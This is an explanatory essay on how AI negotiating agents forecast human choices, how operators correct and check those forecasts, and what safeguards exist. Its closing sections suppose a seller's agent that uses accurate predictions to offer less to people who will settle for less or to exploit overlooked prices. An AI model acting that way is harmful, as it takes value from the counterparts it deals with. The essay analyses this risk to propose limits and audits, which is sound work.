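One person's mistake can lower the price for another. Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, give the example of printers, whose buyers may not think about the price of ink. Suppose, with invented figures, that a printer costs 100 dollars to make and sells for 80. Half of the buyers are naive and later pay 40 dollars more for ink than it costs the firm. The other half are sophisticated and get cheap ink elsewhere. The firm loses 20 dollars on every printer but breaks even, because the 20 dollars each naive buyer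 pays above the firm's costs covers the 20 dollars each sophisticated buyer saves.

A competitor that explained the trick and offered a printer for 100 dollars, with ink at cost, would sell nothing, because buyers who understand the trick do better with the 80-dollar printer and ink from elsewhere. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing" and show that hidden prices can persist in highly competitive markets, even when advertising is free.

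This limits how much self-correction can help naive people. An agent that overestimated buyers' rationality would expect all of them to avoid the expensive ink, so it would price the printer at 100 dollars and lose customers to firms that charge 80. Its principal would then have good reason to switch to an agent that correctly forecasts people's mistakes and profits from them. After the switch, a naive buyer would pay 120 dollars in total instead of 100.

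Naive families can lose school places to sophisticated ones in a similar way. Under the procedure Boston once used, each school first filled its places with students who ranked it first, and these places were final. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cy all like school A best, then B, then C, and each school has one place. Cy has priority at A and Ann has priority at B. If all three rank honestly, Cy gets A, Ann gets B and Ben gets C. But if Ben ranks B first and the others still rank honestly, he gets B at once. Cy still gets A, and Ann ends up at C because B is already full.

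In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) proved that honest students in effect lose their priority to strategic ones. In the best equilibrium of the Boston system, strategic students do at least as well as under deferred acceptance, where acceptances stay provisional until the end. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues found that many unassigned students could have got into a school on their list with a different strategy. This unfairness was an important argument in Boston's decision to change the rules.

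An agent that expected every family to be strategic would miss the problem. It would predict that Ann also ranks B first and gets in because of her priority, so Boston's old system and deferred acceptance would appear to give the same result.

Honest families don't always lose, though. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) shows that in large markets where many students have the same priority, many honest students can prefer the Boston system and many strategic ones can prefer deferred acceptance. For example, the Boston system helps a student whose favourite school is everyone else's fallback, because the school fills its places before the others turn to it. An assessor therefore needs to know what the users want as well as how many of them are naive.

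### What people lose by adjusting

People may also change their behaviour because of what they expect from AI. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play the three-player guessing game. The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against language models, mainly because more of them chose the equilibrium number, 0, against the models. Of the 11 who chose 0 against the models, six expected the models to reason their way to it, and four expected them to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize. The difference in averages was 4.1 points and no longer significant after excluding the session in which this game came first, where practice could matter most.

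The students who chose 0 expected too much of the models, but they lost nothing by it. Both models chose 50, and in this game any lower number beats two opponents who choose the same number. If one model had chosen 50 and the other 30, a student who chose 0 would have lost to the model that chose 30, but a student who chose 20 would have won.

People who don't deal with an agent may also become less cooperative. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, told 81 people in Germany that nobody in their group of four could use AI. Another 80 were told that they couldn't use it themselves but that some of the others might. In a public goods game, people contributed an average of 9.53 of their 20 tokens when nobody could use AI and 7.39 when others might, a drop of 22 percent. Every token contributed increased the group's total earnings by 0.6 coins,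 so if all four players contributed 2.14 fewer tokens, each would earn about 1.3 coins (5 percent) less.

The same people also played a game in which the lowest effort in the group determined what everyone got back from the joint project. Average effort fell from 12.62 to 10.4 hours out of 20. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted the opposite, because AI advice could help people see that everyone gains from maximum effort. When they asked two models for advice 100 times each, Gemini 3 Fast recommended maximum effort 95 times, but ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended no effort 81 times. So whether people were right to be wary depends on which model the others would have used. Both results are statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.042 for contributions and 0.031 for effort).

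Neither experiment isolates an agent's forecast error. Barak and Costa-Gomes's students made their choices before they saw what the models had chosen, and Atella-Suri and Kube measured how people reacted to the mere possibility of others using AI. People could have these losses even if every agent forecast their behaviour perfectly, so an assessor should record them separately.

People's reactions to AI can also move money from an agent's principal to its counterparts. In the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, all the players were human, but some were labelled AI. In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned 72.5 pence per round and those labelled human earned 87.9. Players in groups with only human labels earned 80.5, so on average people did better bargaining with "AI" than they would have among themselves. The gap between the two labels was 22 pence when most of the group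 had human labels and 12 pence when most had AI labels. If people treat real agents the same way, the first firms to delegate may lose the most, because most of their counterparts will still be people.

### When people gain from the agent's mistake

Some agents' mistakes benefit the people they deal with. GPT-4o accepted 1 dollar out of 100 every time in Wang and colleagues' tests, so a person who knew this could offer it 1 dollar and keep 99. The best offer to a human responder earns the proposer 57 dollars on average, so the person would gain 42 dollars by dealing with the agent instead. The agent's principal would get 1 dollar instead of about 38. In the guessing game, an agent that guesses too low leaves the prize for someone else. Qian and colleagues likewise found that language models accepted most of the trades others offered them.

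People can exploit an agent that accepts tiny offers only if they know it does, and some models don't accept them. In tests by Fu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 accepted 30 points out of 100 only 62 percent of the time, so it would probably have refused an offer of 1 point.

The agent's principal, who may be a consumer, pays for these gains. *The Automated but Risky Game* describes shoppers whose agents run small models on the shoppers' own devices, while large merchants use more capable models in the cloud. If a shopper's agent accepts bad terms too readily, the merchant gains.

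## Correcting the agent and checking the correction

An operator can correct an agent's forecast of how people will behave in several ways. The easiest is to change the agent's instructions, while others require records of what people did or a newly trained model. A more accurate forecast doesn't guarantee better deals, so the operator also has to test the corrected agent with real people.

### Telling the agent how people behave

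The simplest remedy is to write the missing fact into the agent's instructions, for example that most suppliers refuse an offer of 20 out of 100. This works only if the operator has a reliable figure and the agent acts on it.

Capable models can respond sensibly to such facts. Teo told Qwen 2.5 models how much the other players in a public goods game contributed on average, then asked how much the models would contribute. For each extra token in the stated average, the largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more, about as much as people who match others' contributions. A much smaller version gave 0.12 to 0.23 more. But no model lowered its contributions over the rounds as steeply as people do. Among 360 combinations of model and settings, the steepest fall was 0.63 tokens per round, compared with 0.91 for people.

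General advice to think about the other side seems to help less. Yadav and colleagues had six models bargain with each other over $10 and compared their opening proposals with norms from earlier research on people. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, prompting proposers to work out what the other side believed, wanted and intended lowered their score for deviation from those norms by 0.164, but asking for no reasoning lowered it by 0.140. Most effects of the reasoning method also disappeared in a reanalysis that allowed for similarities between the simulations.

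Assigning the agents an attitude had a clearer effect. Agents told to be fair opened with a fair strategy in 848 of 900 games. Agents told to be greedy nearly always chose a greedy strategy, but they kept only 60 to 64 percent of the money on average, below the norm of at least 70 percent for greedy people. An instruction can therefore shift an agent's behavior in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

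Other changes to the prompt have less predictable effects. When Wang and colleagues gave four models personas, such as an age or an occupation, the models' decisions in economic games changed significantly in 35.7 percent of the comparisons. Replacing open answers with multiple choice changed their decisions in 55 percent. Neither change shifted the decisions consistently in one direction. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, made no significant difference.

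It is also hard to make one model's choices vary as much as those of a group of people. The spread of GPT-4o's choices was 0.054, compared with 0.231 for people. Llama 3.1 8B had a similar spread to people, at 0.218, but its choices were the least like theirs in a statistical comparison. Teo pooled agents with different settings, which raised the spread in one measure from 0.109 to 0.179, closer to the 0.200 for people. None of the 360 combinations reproduced the human distribution by itself.

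### Estimating the acceptance curve from live offers

If an agent negotiates often, its operator can measure which offers people accept. Suppose the agent divides 100 dollars and people accept five different offers at the following invented rates.

| Offer | Share who accept | Principal's average payoff | Counterpart's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 27 | 3 |
| 20 | 45% | 36 | 9 |
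| 30 | 80% | 56 | 24 |
| 40 | 95% | 57 | 38 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |

The best offer for the principal is 40, which earns 57 dollars on average.

A small sample can hide this. If the agent tries each offer on only five people, there is a 13 percent chance that at least four of them accept 20. The agent would then estimate that offering 20 earns at least 64 dollars, which is more than the 60 it would estimate for offering 40 even if all five accepted. Switching to 20 would actually cost the principal 21 dollars per bargain and the counterpart 29.

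With 20 people per offer, that mistake becomes rare, but the agent would still rank 30 above 40 about 41 percent of the time. It would need about 7,500 people per offer for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The principal has little reason to pay for such a test, because offering 30 costs it only 1 dollar, while the counterpart loses 14. An operator can protect counterparts at almost no cost by treating such close results as a tie and choosing the higher offer.

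The best offer also changes with the population. In the next table, the acceptance rate for an offer of 30 resembles that of the Kenyan farmers, almost half of whom refused such an offer. The other rates are invented.

| Offer | Share who accept in a stricter group | Principal's average payoff | Counterpart's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 20% | 16 | 4 |
| 30 | 55% | 38.5 | 16.5 |
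| 40 | 75% | 45 | 30 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |

The principal now does best by offering 50. An agent that learned from the first group would offer 40, which costs its principal 5 dollars and the counterpart 20.

Collecting the data also costs money, because the agent can only learn how people respond to an offer of 10 by making some people that offer. If it does this with 20 people from the first group, the principal loses about 600 dollars compared with offering 40, and those people lose about 700. The operator can limit these losses by testing mainly offers near the current best one.

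The curve can also go out of date because people react to their own results. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, a paper on repeated contests between guards and attackers, points out that models built from past attacks leave out how attackers adapt after a success or failure. A supplier who got a better price by refusing last month may refuse more readily this month.

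### Fitting a model of how people choose

A fitted model can make better use of limited data because it links the acceptance rates to each other. In the quantal response model, someone who values refusing as much as t dollars accepts an offer of x with probability

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(x − t)))

Slips alone can't explain why most people refuse low offers, so the operator has to estimate t as well as λ. In the first group, 80 percent accept $30 and 95 percent accept $40, which gives λ = 0.156 per dollar and t = $21. The model then predicts that 46 percent accept $20, close to the true 45 percent. But it predicts that only 15 percent accept $10, and the true rate is 30 percent, so a formula that fits well near the best offer may not fit elsewhere.

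The level-k model suits simultaneous choices, such as those in the guessing game. The operator estimates how many people stop at each level of reasoning and calculates the best reply to that mixture. The model adds little when people already know what the agent has done. Attackers in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013) see the defender's plan before they choose, so Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues used a quantal response model instead.

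Security games provide some of the best evidence on fitted models. In these games, a defender has too few guards to cover every target, so it protects each one with some probability. The attacker learns these probabilities and picks a target. The equilibrium plan assumes that the attacker always picks the target with the highest expected payoff. Los Angeles International Airport began using a system based on this assumption to schedule security staff in 2007.

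Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, had 218 people play 2,960 games modelled on the airport. In one version with eight doors, the equilibrium plan would have earned the defender 0.39 points if attackers had chosen their best door. When people had full information about the guards, only 12.5 percent chose that door. Others chose doors with much weaker protection, and the defender averaged −2.19 points.

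A rival plan allowed for attackers who settle for a nearly optimal door and who misjudge how likely each door is to have a guard. The most it could earn was −0.30, but it earned that when the attacker chose any of five of the eight doors. Since 95 percent of people chose one of those five, it averaged −0.33.

In another version with full information, however, the equilibrium plan did significantly better than every other plan. Pita and colleagues then retuned their own plan, and it outperformed the equilibrium plan with 40 new players, so the result depended partly on the tuning.

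Yang and colleagues estimated λ by finding the value that made people's recorded choices most likely. They got 0.76 from one sample and 0.55 from another, but plans based on the two values performed about equally well. Each plan did significantly better than the equilibrium plan in six of seven games. In all seven games, both also did better than a plan that prepares for the worst possible attack.

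The main advantage of a quantal response is that it assigns every target some chance of attack. In one game, a target offered attackers a reward of only 1 point and a penalty of 10, so the plan by Pita and colleagues left it almost unguarded. About 10 percent of people attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points when they found it unguarded.

On new data, the equilibrium forecast and the quantal response forecast with λ = 0.76 were equally good at predicting the single most likely target, with 67 percent of people choosing a different one in both cases. But the defender needed to know what share of people would choose each target to decide how to divide its guards, and the quantal response forecast predicted those shares more accurately. It scored 0.23 on a measure of distance from the real shares, compared with 0.76 for the equilibrium forecast.

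The players in these experiments were students and online workers who risked small sums. Real attackers have more at stake and more time to plan, so the advantage over the equilibrium strategy could be smaller against them.

### Training on human choices

Training a language model on human choices takes more data and computing, but the model can then forecast behaviour in many situations. The best-known example is Centaur, which *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduced in 2025. Its developers trained Llama 3.1 70B on the results of psychological experiments, covering more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks (Pirolli, 2025, *Not Even Wrong*).

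*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than models designed for individual tasks, and that it also worked on new tasks. Training can help with the gambles on which language models overestimated people's rationality. Liu and colleagues cite a language model that predicted people's choices well after training on the same collection of gambles.

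But a model that predicts single choices well may simulate a whole sequence badly. When Centaur predicts someone's next choice, it uses that person's real earlier choices, but in a simulation it has to use its own. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a task in which the better of two options changes partway through. People switch after several trials, but in some simulations Centaur never did. The original Llama model predicted individual choices less accurately, yet its simulated behaviour came closer to the expected switch. An agent built on Centaur might therefore correctly predict the reply to an opening offer but mispredict the rest of the negotiation.

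*Cross-Centaur* (2026) tries to predict a particular person's behaviour in one task from their behaviour in another. Its prediction error was lower than Centaur's (0.774 compared with 0.932 in one test). Shuffling the records raised the error only to 0.798, which suggests that most of the improvement came from learning how people behave in general. A firm may therefore gain little from using customers' behaviour in unrelated tasks to tailor offers to each of them.

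Other projects use different data or training methods. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* describes models trained on surveys, social media and the behavioural science literature. In one project, reinforcement learning on risky choices produced reasoning that made predictions more accurate. Reasoning had pushed Liu and colleagues' models towards expected value, so this result suggests that the problem lies in what the models have learned rather than in reasoning itself. Another project, GeCCo, involves no such training. A language model writes short programs that describe how people choose, and these predicted behaviour at least as well as Centaur. An assessor can read the programs to see which assumptions about people they contain.

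Critics doubt that Centaur's accuracy shows an understanding of people. Pirolli argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) says that judging such a model requires examining its training data carefully. An operator who only needs an acceptance rate may not care how the model arrives at it. The criticism matters more when the agent proposes an unfamiliar kind of contract, because the training data may contain nothing like it.

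### Choosing an action that suits several kinds of people

Operators often can't tell which model of people is right. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) notes that researchers haven't agreed on which model best describes human biases. Instead of relying on one model, an agent can look for an action that does reasonably well under several.

The next table applies this to the two groups above and shows how much the principal loses with each offer compared with the best offer for that group.

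| Offer | Loss with the first group | Loss with the stricter group | Larger of the two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| 20 | 21 | 34 | 34 |
| 30 | 1 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 40 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

An agent that doesn't know which group it faces can offer 40 dollars and lose no more than 5. But the best offer depends on which groups the operator includes. If the operator adds perfectly rational people, who accept anything, offering 40 loses 30 dollars with them because they would have accepted 10. The offer with the smallest maximum loss is then 30 dollars, which loses at most 20. Including an unrealistic model of people as a precaution can therefore bring back part of the original error.

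*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Pita, John and colleagues, tested a similar method, which limits how much an attacker's mistake can hurt the defender. If the attacker loses one point through a poor choice, the defender may lose at most one point compared with the planned result. The method doesn't require an estimate of how often people make each mistake. In 104 settings, played by 363 people in 2012, it did at least as well as the quantal response plan more than 90 percent of the time.

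A year later, a better model of people again produced a better plan than the robust method. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) assumed that attackers add up separate impressions of the reward, the penalty and the chance of meeting a guard, rather than calculating expected payoffs. The researchers estimated the weights from the choices of 33 people. In 22 new games, the resulting plan did significantly better than the robust plan 13 times and significantly worse once. When they gave the robust plan the same account of what attackers value and tuned its limit on losses, the model-based plan did significantly better 5 times and significantly worse 3 times. A better account of what people care about seems to have mattered more than the choice between the two methods.

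The fitted plan also worked with 27 current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. They played more rationally than the online workers, but the plan still did better than the equilibrium plan in all 22 games, and the difference was significant in 19. The fitted plan did less well in a larger game with 24 targets, where it did significantly better than the robust plan in 8 games and worse in 3. After the researchers re-estimated the weights from 388 choices in the larger game, it did significantly better in 11 games and worse in 1. An operator who moves an agent to a new market may therefore need only a few hundred observations from that market to update it.

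### Checking the correction

An assessor can check a corrected agent in four steps.

1. Test it on people whose choices played no part in the correction. If the same person appears in both sets of data, the agent may seem to predict people in general when it has only learned that person's habits.
2. Let it make its own offers, and compare its average payoff with what the best reply to the same people would have earned.
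3. Report the results separately for each group the agent will deal with, for both the principal and the counterparts.
4. Count the negotiations that break down and the deals that are very unequal.

The second step is necessary because forecast accuracy can be misleading. The fitted curve above was wrong by 15 percentage points for an offer of 10, but this does no harm because 10 is a poor offer either way. An error of only 3 points for an offer of 30 would make 30 look better than 40 and cost the counterpart 14 dollars. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) trains the model of attackers to improve the defender's payoff directly, which worked better than first making the forecasts as accurate as possible. The resulting forecasts were most accurate for the targets that mattered most to the defender. Ratings by human reviewers are no substitute for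 measured payoffs, because reviewers may overestimate people's rationality too.

Reporting results separately for each group can reveal problems that are hard to see in the overall average. If the agent offers 40 to equal numbers of people from the two groups above, 15 percent refuse overall, but 5 percent refuse in one group and 25 percent in the other. With 100 people from the stricter group, the assessor can measure that group's refusal rate to within about 8 percentage points.

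Refusals can also fall while the terms get worse. Suppose half of people accept any offer of 20 dollars or more, and the other half accept only 40 or more. An agent that has to treat everyone alike does best by offering 40, which everybody accepts. An agent that can tell the two halves apart offers 20 to the first and 40 to the second. Nobody refuses in either case, but the principal's average payoff rises from 60 to 70 dollars, and half of the counterparts get 20 dollars instead of 40. The assessor will notice this only by looking at the terms of the deals.

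### Using an accurate forecast against people

The agent in this example judges everyone correctly and earns more by identifying the people who will settle for less. This illustrates the main objection to correcting agents, which is that predicting human weaknesses accurately can help an agent exploit them.

The security researchers wanted to take advantage of attackers' errors. Yang and colleagues criticise equilibrium plans because they fail to "exploit known weaknesses" in attackers' decisions, and Pita and colleagues (2010) recommend exploiting people's misjudgment of probabilities. Few people would object when the other side is an attacker, but a seller's agent could use the same methods on customers. Yadav and colleagues warn that agents that understand other minds better could exploit people's cognitive and emotional vulnerabilities to influence what they buy. They call for limits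 on reasoning about other minds in financial decisions and personal persuasion.

Correcting an agent can help or hurt the person it deals with, depending on which mistake it learns to expect. If it learns that people refuse 10 dollars, it has a reason to offer more, and both sides gain. If it learns that people overlook the price of ink or bid too much in an auction, it has a reason to take advantage of them. Leaving agents uncorrected would prevent some exploitation, but people would keep losing deals that both sides wanted.

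The most direct protection is to limit what the agent may do. The operator could set a minimum offer of 40, or forbid offers that depend on a prediction of how little someone will accept. Either rule would stop the agent in the example from offering 20. But the rule costs the principal 10 dollars per bargain, so a firm that adopts it voluntarily earns less than a competitor that doesn't. A law that applied to both would remove this disadvantage. Rules also cover only the tactics their writers thought of. An agent with a minimum offer might still add a fee or wear people down with delays.

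Another option is to have the agent consider both sides' gains. Maximising the total gain would prevent many refused offers. In the first group above, it would raise the offer from 40 to 50, because everyone accepts 50. But it wouldn't prevent exploitation in the example with two halves, where the total is 100 dollars with either agent. The target also has to reward an even division, for example by multiplying the two average payoffs. This gives 60 × 40 = 2,400 when everyone gets the same offer and 70 × 30 = 2,100 when the agent tells people apart. The principal still has to accept the lower payoff. In real trades, the agent also has to estimate what a deal is worth to the counterpart, who may prefer not to reveal it.

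Disclosure is less demanding for the firm but protects people less. Someone who learns that others got 40 dollars might refuse 20, but they benefit only if the agent then makes a better offer. A general notice that an agent uses predictions wouldn't tell them how much others got. Firms have reasons to avoid disclosure, since an AI label can lower an agent's earnings and, as in the printer example, explaining a trick may win no customers. An outside auditor with access to all the agent's offers could find a pattern that no single customer can see, but somebody would still need the power to make the firm change those offers.
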